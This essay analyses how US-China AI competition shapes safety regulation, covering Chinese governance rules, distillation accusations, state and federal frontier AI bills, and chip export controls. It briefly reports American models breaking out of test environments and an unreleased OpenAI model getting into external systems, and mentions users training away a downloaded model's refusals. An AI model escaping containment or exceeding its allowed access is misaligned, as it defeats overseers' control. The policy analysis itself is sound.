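China addresses the dangers that most worry American frontier developers mainly in non-binding documents. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers loss of human control and the use of AI to develop weapons. The revised version also warns that open-source release can spread a model's defects and make misuse easier. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance, promising among other things to test their models for dangers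 before release. Zhipu (now Z.ai) had already joined an international set of commitments in Seoul that May. Companies face no legal penalty for breaking either set of commitments.

Competition has probably loosened the binding rules. The first draft of the 2023 measures, published in April as Chinese companies hurried to compete with ChatGPT, would have made providers responsible for the accuracy of their training data. It also gave them three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. The final version, published in July, required providers to take effective steps to improve the data, dropped the three-month deadline, and exempted research and products not offered to the public in China. Chinese companies and academics had complained about the draft, and the ministries for science and industry joined the regulator in issuing the final text. Fear of falling behind the United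 States would explain these changes well, but so would lobbying by companies that wanted to avoid the expense.

It is less clear that competition stalled China's general AI law. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 it replaced the item with a vague reference to legislation for AI's healthy development. China instead amended its Cybersecurity Law to add a short article, in force since January 2026, that supports AI research and calls for better risk monitoring. The 2025 plan came out a few months after R1, when officials had an obvious reason not to burden a successful industry. But Chinese regulators already preferred narrow rules that they could write quickly, and some legal scholars thought the technology too unsettled for a general law.

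Competition has changed China's controls on political content very little. The regulator reported in June 2025 that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. When CAISI questioned Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test, compared with 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot might have relaxed the model's censorship for foreign customers, but the difference could also come from the texts available in each language.

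China therefore has a regulator that can demand information and impose consequences, which is more than American developers face from CAISI. But the regulator works largely out of public view and focuses mainly on political stability. Hajdari also notes that the rules don't cover changes made after release. If someone in another country downloads Kimi and trains away its refusals, the Chinese review has no further effect. The binding rules also do little about a model that is very good at breaking into Linux servers, provided its answers on Chinese politics are acceptable.

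### The accusations of copying

American companies and officials say Chinese developers owe part of their progress to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a company distills a competitor's model and the competitor's terms of use forbid it.

OpenAI made the accusation against DeepSeek within days of R1's release. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. After Kimi K3 came out, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, alleged "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable model,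 according to Forkast.

Anthropic's figures are specific, but they come from its own records. The company also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter export controls. Account records can show that someone collected a lot of answers, but not how much those answers improved a particular model.

DeepSeek gave its fullest reply to the scientists who reviewed its *Nature* paper. It denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, which would have included some AI-generated text. The Chinese government usually responds more generally that the United States is suppressing Chinese companies without justification and that China protects intellectual property. This does not address the details of the accounts, but the US government has not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge them.

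If the accusations are true, faster progress by an American developer also speeds up its Chinese pursuers, as in Gan's model of two countries. Copying could also weaken safety, because a distilled model may acquire the original's skills without its monitoring or refusals.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than the leading American models. A model trained on Claude's answers would learn little from questions Claude refuses, so American safeguards might have limited Chinese models too for a time. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that this protection was temporary. Moonshot traced the model's new hacking ability to its own training data and reinforcement learning, and its hacking score rose from 33.3% to 90.5% before the company cut it back.

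## The China argument in American and European lawmaking

When American legislators propose a safety rule for AI, opponents often reply that it would slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on. Chinese developers would in fact escape much of what an American safety bill would require, because China's binding rules mostly concern political content. The argument was in use before ChatGPT's release. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, told the Senate that if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

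### How the argument spread

Zuckerberg's testimony is one of many examples in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article draws on research that its author did with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and two other colleagues. It traces the idea of a race through newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions and press reports, and adds interviews with China specialists. Its account begins in 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030.

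OpenAI used the China argument early. According to a New Yorker report that the article cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

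People worried about AI safety also promoted the idea. Under President Biden, the case for keeping advanced chips from China came partly from research groups funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the same case. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

This method can establish who used the argument, when, and what they stood to gain. It is much less able to show whether the argument influenced legislators, because it collects examples of that argument without comparing it with others they heard, such as those about cost or free speech. Transformer also accepts that some of the people warning about China are sincere.

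*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of recurring themes in the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses described AI as inevitable, yet so fragile that anything beyond light regulation would stall it. A witness could reconcile these claims by saying that AI will arrive whatever Congress does and that only America's lead is fragile. The case against regulation therefore relies heavily on the threat from China.

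Biden's senior officials seem to have taken that threat seriously. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters' account of background conversations in which the officials said they calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Yet Biden also issued the first federal safety requirements for frontier developers, so his officials evidently thought the United States could both compete with China and regulate its own companies.

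### The repeal of the 2023 order

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

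R1 cannot have caused the repeal, because the Republican Party had promised it six months earlier, in its July 2024 election platform. The platform said the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Fear of China in general may have contributed to the promise, but it was not among the platform's stated reasons, and Sacks cited R1 as a reason only later.

The July 2025 action plan, whose full title begins "Winning the Race", shows the same mixture. It opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance", and it tells federal agencies to remove rules that hold AI back and to steer AI funding away from states with burdensome regulations. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that the plan also orders officials to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk. These deletions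 do not help anyone build a better model than DeepSeek's, so ideology explains them much better than competition with China does.

### A new name for the testing institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test frontier models. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules, and to evaluate "adversary AI systems". The action plan then added the task of checking Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

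By dropping the word "safety" from the institute's name, the government signaled to developers that it now cared less about the subject. But rivalry with China also gave the institute a reason to exist under an administration that might otherwise have closed it, and its tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models are some of the best public evidence on Chinese safeguards. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and have it assess both American systems and those of competitors. But CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models don't make American companies more accountable, and it still tests those companies' unreleased models only under voluntary agreements.

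### California's veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers, submit to audits and be able to shut them down. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI".

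Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill covered only large and expensive models, whatever their use, and could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. A governor has an obvious interest in keeping those companies in the state, even without competition from China. The campaign against the bill may have made the veto easier, but there is no direct evidence that fear of China decided it.

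### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped US states from regulating AI for ten years. Arbel and Tokson report that the head of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China", and that advertisements for it warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, said that month that "the way to beat China in the AI race is to outrace them".

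*The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) reports that the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and others voted for removal once a compromise had collapsed and defeat was certain. Even so, the China argument had failed to keep the Republican majority united, though most of them accepted it. Some cared more about protecting children online or about states' right to make their own laws.

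In November 2025 President Trump tried again to override state AI laws, writing that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Republican leaders tried and failed to put the override into the annual defence bill. Meanwhile a draft executive order leaked. The draft, quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, described California's newest AI law as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk and blamed such laws on people who wanted to capture the regulators by spreading fear. In December Trump signed a version of the order that describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". It set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal money, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

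Companies would want one national rule even if China had no AI industry. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that many of them favour a federal override of state laws to avoid complying with a patchwork of rules. Citing China helps their case because it turns a complaint about legal bills into a matter of national security. The China argument also attracts money. Leading the Future, a political fund that Andreessen Horowitz and a co-founder of OpenAI launched in August 2025, raised over $100 million partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (quoted in Transformer).

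### The laws that passed anyway

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. New York and Illinois followed. The California dates come from *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* by Rijo (2026). The other details in the table come mainly from *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

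| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours, register with the state |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

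California passed its law after R1 had made Chinese competition look much more serious than it did at the time of the veto. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act within days of Trump's order. If fear of China had decided these cases, both governors should have become less willing to sign.

The contents of the laws fit the China argument better. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's requirements that developers undergo audits and be able to shut a model down. Hochul had the RAISE Act rewritten to resemble California's law, and the rewrite cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so that fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones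 that mirror existing industry practice became law. Warnings about China may have helped weaken these laws, but ordinary lobbying over cost would also have favored weaker versions, and nobody has published private records that could distinguish the two influences.

In Bovens's terms, the states have moved a little beyond transparency. A developer that hides a serious incident now risks a penalty, and Illinois will require outside audits.

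### Two federal bills

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its provisions. The bill grew out of their longer June draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have banned state regulation of AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. Rijo and Hashim (2026) describe that draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

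| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ training operations | Above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence from the Commerce Department | Certify themselves |
| Evaluations | Continuous for the very largest developers, plus yearly audits for large ones | Every 180 days |
| Who can stop a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary, provisionally for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request, for an initial 45 days |
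| Later changes | The department can write and update some of the rules | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Overrides similar rules, and also keeps states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |

Both bills would override the central duties of the three state laws. They would also limit the power to stop a model to similar emergencies, those with roughly 50 people dead or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, according to the summary and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

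FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft differ most in what happens to a model while the dispute over it is unresolved. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary can suspend the model before defending the order, and disobeying the order carries fines of up to $10 million a day. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge before blocking the model. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim quotes a critic's complaint that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model running.

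The rules for evaluators matter almost as much. If a developer can hire any evaluator it likes and no one sets a minimum standard, evaluators will win business by being cheap and undemanding, a race to the bottom that would happen even without a foreign rival. On the other hand, Anthropic's draft covers smaller models, and Hashim thinks it deals better with company security, models that escape their test environments and AI that automates AI research.

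Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft bill left out some of what the company wanted and that the company would revise the section on state laws. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces the statement and argues that a court hearing comes too late when a mistake might be irreversible. Cimino defended the hearing, without mentioning China, as protection against government abuse, a natural worry for a company in open conflict with the administration.

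China does appear in the case for FRONTIER, at least by implication. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes the co-sponsor Erin Houchin as saying that innovation and guardrails "are necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". Houchin had just heard that an American model had broken out of its test environment. Trahan promised oversight that would not slow the innovation "that keeps America competitive". A year earlier, politicians had mostly used this language to argue against regulation.

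Cruz's change is the most striking. By September 2026 the senator who had warned against "European style regulations" was negotiating a bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block a release, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state laws, which was still one of Cruz's aims. Meanwhile, by Raschka's measure, Chinese open-weight models were closer to the frontier on release than they had been in early 2025. That summer's accidents with American models explain the shift toward regulation better than anything China did.

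Fear of China can also lead directly to tighter control. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that American officials had begun to use export controls as an unofficial licensing system for American models, partly because they suspected that people in China would use the models to attack American infrastructure. In cases of imminent catastrophic risk, FRONTIER would replace these improvised orders with a single procedure that a developer could challenge in court. Neither FRONTIER nor the Senate bill had become law by early December.

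### How much a safety rule could cost

The China argument is weak against a rule requiring a company to publish a document it has already written, but much stronger against one that allows a model to be suspended. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days behind the best public closed models. If the Commerce Secretary suspended the only American model that was ahead, a 45-day order would use up most of that lead and a 90-day order all of it. The lead might be hard to win back, particularly if the country in front could use its AI to develop the next generation faster.

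Losing to China in AI would also matter more than losing a market in cars or televisions. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Vice President JD Vance feared that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The Chinese government, which makes its country's chatbots censor political questions, would have more influence over the standards other countries adopt. On this view, a safety rule could make the world less safe even if it made American models safer, as a domestic cap on risk does in Gan's two-country model.

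One answer is that several American companies are near the frontier, so suspending one company's model would set the United States back the full 45 days only if no other American developer was close behind. American companies also have much more computing power than China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten, estimates that they have about ten times as much, while figures from Bogaart and colleagues suggest about seven times. A company with that much more computing power can do some testing without falling behind.

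In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts that national security is the right aim but argues that deregulation does not serve it. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri reasons that if leads disappear so quickly, it is foolish to give up lasting safeguards for a few months' advantage. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a permanent lead, but it is weaker against someone who thinks a short lead at the right moment could be decisive.

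Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would give the first country a lasting advantage, because returns to research usually diminish and progress would soon be limited by chips and electricity. They also argue that racing helps the pursuer, because knowledge leaks from the leader. OpenAI showed with o1 in September 2024 that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek had its own four months later. Good evidence supports the claim about leaking knowledge, but the prediction about self-improvement is much less certain, and the strongest version of the China argument depends on that prediction being wrong.

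Most evidence on how regulation affects competitiveness comes from other industries. Abiri cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects. That finding may not apply to AI, where a technical lead may last only two months. The burden on AI developers probably depends on the type of rule, since a compulsory delay slows them down directly, while an incident report takes only some staff time.

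MacCarthy proposes applying safety rules to foreign companies as well as American ones. The law could bar cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face from hosting a foreign open-weight model until it had passed the same safety tests as an American one. Chinese developers would then face the rule whenever they wanted American users, though it would not apply to what they built and used at home.

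### Whether China is racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which quotes this conclusion, adds that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry and compares this lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats.

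The case rests mainly on China's published plans and its investment in AI. The State Council's "AI+" plan does not mention AGI, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes only a promise to "explore development paths" for it. Transformer also notes that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would need. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that talk openly about AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The usual Chinese term for AGI also translates more naturally as "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a technology more like electricity than a superweapon.

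Official documents support only part of the China argument. A comparison from the British International Studies Association finds that China's public statements stress economic and social change more than military uses, though they too describe a competitive world. Governments also do not publish their most sensitive military plans, and China's lack of advanced chips would limit its spending whatever its aims.

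The critics and the lobbyists are partly answering different questions. Even if China has no plan to win a race to superintelligence, it could take the lead if American developers stopped, because its companies are close behind and want to improve their products. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is therefore strong against the claim that Beijing is racing for world domination and that every safeguard must be given up, but weaker against the modest claim that a long American pause would let Chinese companies catch up.

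It does matter for diplomacy, because the story could be self-fulfilling. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the American action plan came out. A Chinese participant said that its first line, about global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. This is one anecdote, but something similar happens in Washington, where each Chinese release becomes a reason to regulate less.

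### Europe's postponement

The European Union also delayed part of its AI law, but for reasons that had less to do with China. The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to wait until technical standards and guidance were ready, with a final deadline that would apply even if they were not. Parliament and the member governments agreed in May 2026 on fixed dates instead, 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as toys and lifts. They also gave developers a few extra months to mark AI-generated content and banned systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

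The Commission justified the delay by saying that the standards were unfinished, which was true. The European standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025, and without standards companies would have had to guess how to comply. The standards would probably have been late even if Europe had no foreign competitors.

But the Commission presented the wider package, which also changed privacy and data rules, as a way to cut costs and make Europe more competitive. Its April 2025 plan for AI, which Abiri cites, had already set the goal of becoming a global leader in the technology. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause for the sake of competitiveness. The Commission refused, then proposed a delay four months later. The standards were already late when it refused, so their lateness alone does not explain the change of mind, and pressure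 over competitiveness probably made the difference.

Much of that pressure came from the United States. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vance warned European leaders that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and Abiri describes the US government as pressing its allies to deregulate. European companies also lose far more business to American AI developers than to Chinese ones. Competition between states therefore probably contributed to the delay, with the United States, an ally, as Europe's main competitor.

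The postponement did little for frontier developers, because the new law left in place the Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models. Those duties had applied since August 2025 and included safety testing and incident reports for the most capable models.

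## Chip export controls and state spending on computing power

A government that does not want to slow its own AI developers can try to slow a rival's. Since October 2022, the United States has done this by limiting China's supply of the chips used to train and run large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Because the chips depend on American technology, the United States claims the power to control their sale even between foreign countries.

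### Which chips need a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. It rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China. So do some slower chips with high performance for their size, because a buyer could otherwise get around the threshold by wiring many of them together.

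Nvidia has twice designed chips to fit under the limits. The 2022 rule covered only fast chips that also exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chip but had slower connections. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap in the 2022 rule. Nvidia responded with the H20, rated at about half the rule's performance threshold. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer.

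Until January 2026, the bureau's default was to refuse licences to sell China chips as good as the H200. It now considers H200 applications case by case. The seller must show that the sale will not leave American customers short of chips, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips, so they travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff on them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that the change followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

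Export licensing protects security only if officials are free to refuse applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau that issues the licences, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

### The chips China did not take

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in late November. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. China had imported few of the H200s available to it. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July, even though Washington had licensed more buyers.

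By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. It then stopped shipping them and did not say why or whether it would resume.

Beijing has restricted its companies' access to chips even though they need more computing power. AsiaOne attributes the restrictions to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology. A government racing to build superintelligence would probably let its companies have every good chip they could get. The restrictions therefore support the critics who doubt that Beijing is racing, though it may also have been bargaining with Washington or have thought its own chips good enough.

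### Computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company that could not import chips could often rent them from a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Representative Michael Lawler told Congress this let China "access our tech through the cloud", and that the House passed his bill to extend the controls to remote access.

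The administration acted before the Senate did, during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed also diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. The department issued its new rule on 16 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

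The rule requires a licence to send restricted chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million. About 760 H200 chips reach that total. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers much smaller projects. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's job among several buildings.

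The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires data centre owners to get a licence if they start renting to Chinese companies after the chips arrive. Those already doing so have 90 days to get one. The bureau will decide each case separately, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Because of the risk of smuggling, chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now need a licence too, unless the sender meets reporting requirements and the recipient is an American company or belongs to one. The document also formally abolishes the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing, which was never enforced.

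To comply with chip export controls, data centres must find out who owns their customers. To check whether a country was keeping a promise to pause AI development, inspectors would also need records of who uses large amounts of computing power. For now, only American officials can demand these records, and China would be unlikely to accept the United States as the inspector.

Congress may go further. Three bills could become part of the annual defence act:

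- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, and let Congress review licences.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department track where chips go.
- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment.

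Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the defense bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In September, Senate Democrats had pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Tighter controls therefore have support in both parties, and few safety rules for American developers have as much.

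### How a lead could buy time

Some people support the controls for safety reasons. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called them a way to create a "security buffer". He argued that if the United States were one or two years ahead, its developers could use part of that lead to learn to understand their models before building more powerful ones. Amodei's 2026 plan for slowing development also relies on the controls.

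Suppose Northgate, the invented Californian company, finishes a model L months before any rival can match it. It can then test the model for up to L extra months and still release it first. If L is six and Northgate adds two months of testing, it releases the model four months before any rival can match it.

If Northgate tests every model for two extra months, the effect on its lead depends on whether its researchers keep developing the next model during the tests. If they do, each model is ready for testing on time and every release is four months ahead, so Northgate loses two months of its lead only once. If it halts development for two months with each model, and the rival keeps advancing at the same speed, the lead falls from six months to four, then to two, then to nothing. Longer testing before release therefore reduces the lead much less than repeated pauses do, but it offers less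 protection against a model that could do damage inside the company, as OpenAI's unreleased model did when it got into external systems during tests.

If Northgate also has an American competitor one month behind it, then acting alone it can take only one extra month before that competitor catches up, however far behind China is. Export controls don't slow the American competitor. To use the other five months, the American companies would need a common rule, and Congress has not passed one.

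The lead is also shorter than Amodei hoped. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, the best open-weight models were only about two months behind on general ability and about half a year behind in hacking. Catching up might take longer than these gaps suggest if the follower depends on the leader's discoveries, as in Gan's model.

### Whether the time goes to safety

OpenAI delayed models for safety reasons in 2026, which shows that a developer sometimes uses time for safety. But its closest competitors were American, and it did not credit the chip controls with giving it the time. In 2025, when the controls had been in force for more than two years, staff and outside testers had only days for testing.

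American officials mostly treat the lead as something to keep. Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the November rule by citing the risk that China would use advanced AI for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It did not cite extra testing time for American developers. The Department of War wants new models within 30 days of their public release. Without a rule that reserves some of the lead for testing, companies can use all of it to develop the next model.

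Controls could still make the world safer by limiting what developers with weak safeguards can build. The bureau's reasons fit this argument better than the one about time. But a developer short of chips may cut safety training before anything else, as industry observers say has happened in China.

### A longer lead or a faster rival

Chinese developers have said that the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor with unlimited computing power, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Clark's company campaigns for the controls, but Liang had no reason to exaggerate their effect.

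Closed models' lead over new open-weight ones has roughly halved since R1's release. The lead might have shrunk faster without the export controls, so this doesn't prove that they failed. Chinese developers have also become more efficient and had access to rented chips, and American companies accuse them of copying.

The controls have probably also helped China's own chipmakers by giving them customers. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made chips had taken over the Chinese market by the time the first H200s arrived. The state has paid for some of this growth. Its main chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019, and 344 billion in 2024, which was more than the first two rounds combined. China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls, but they gave Beijing a strong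 reason to spend more on it.

Bessent thinks China's chips are "probably many years behind". If so, whether the controls help depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives by 2028, a better Chinese chip in 2035 would come too late to matter. If it takes until the late 2030s, the United States may have gained a few months now but created a rival that it can no longer cut off. Limits on chipmaking equipment are meant to prevent this, so the bill aimed at the Netherlands and Japan may matter more in the long run than the one on Blackwell chips.

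### China's objections and the effect on talks

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the latter meaning that the United States was applying its own law to other countries' business. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said Washington had stretched the idea of national security too far, abused export controls and suppressed China's high-tech industries without justification, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the rule departed from an "important consensus" between the two presidents and disrupted global supply chains, and that it asked Washington to return to consultations and threatened countermeasures.

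The complaint about jurisdiction is accurate, since a Malaysian data centre may now need American permission to serve a Chinese customer. It is harder to tell whether the security reasons are a pretext, because the United States openly wants to stay ahead of China in AI, and a shopping website and a weapons laboratory can use the same chips. China also uses export controls. It responded to earlier American controls by limiting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals.

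The Cairo Review published a broader case against the controls in 2025. Its author, who took part in meetings around that year's Paris summit, argues that the controls have blocked any international safety regime, because none can work without China's government and companies. The essay also warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan, or either side might attack the other's data centres, if it believed its rival was about to build AGI. It quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

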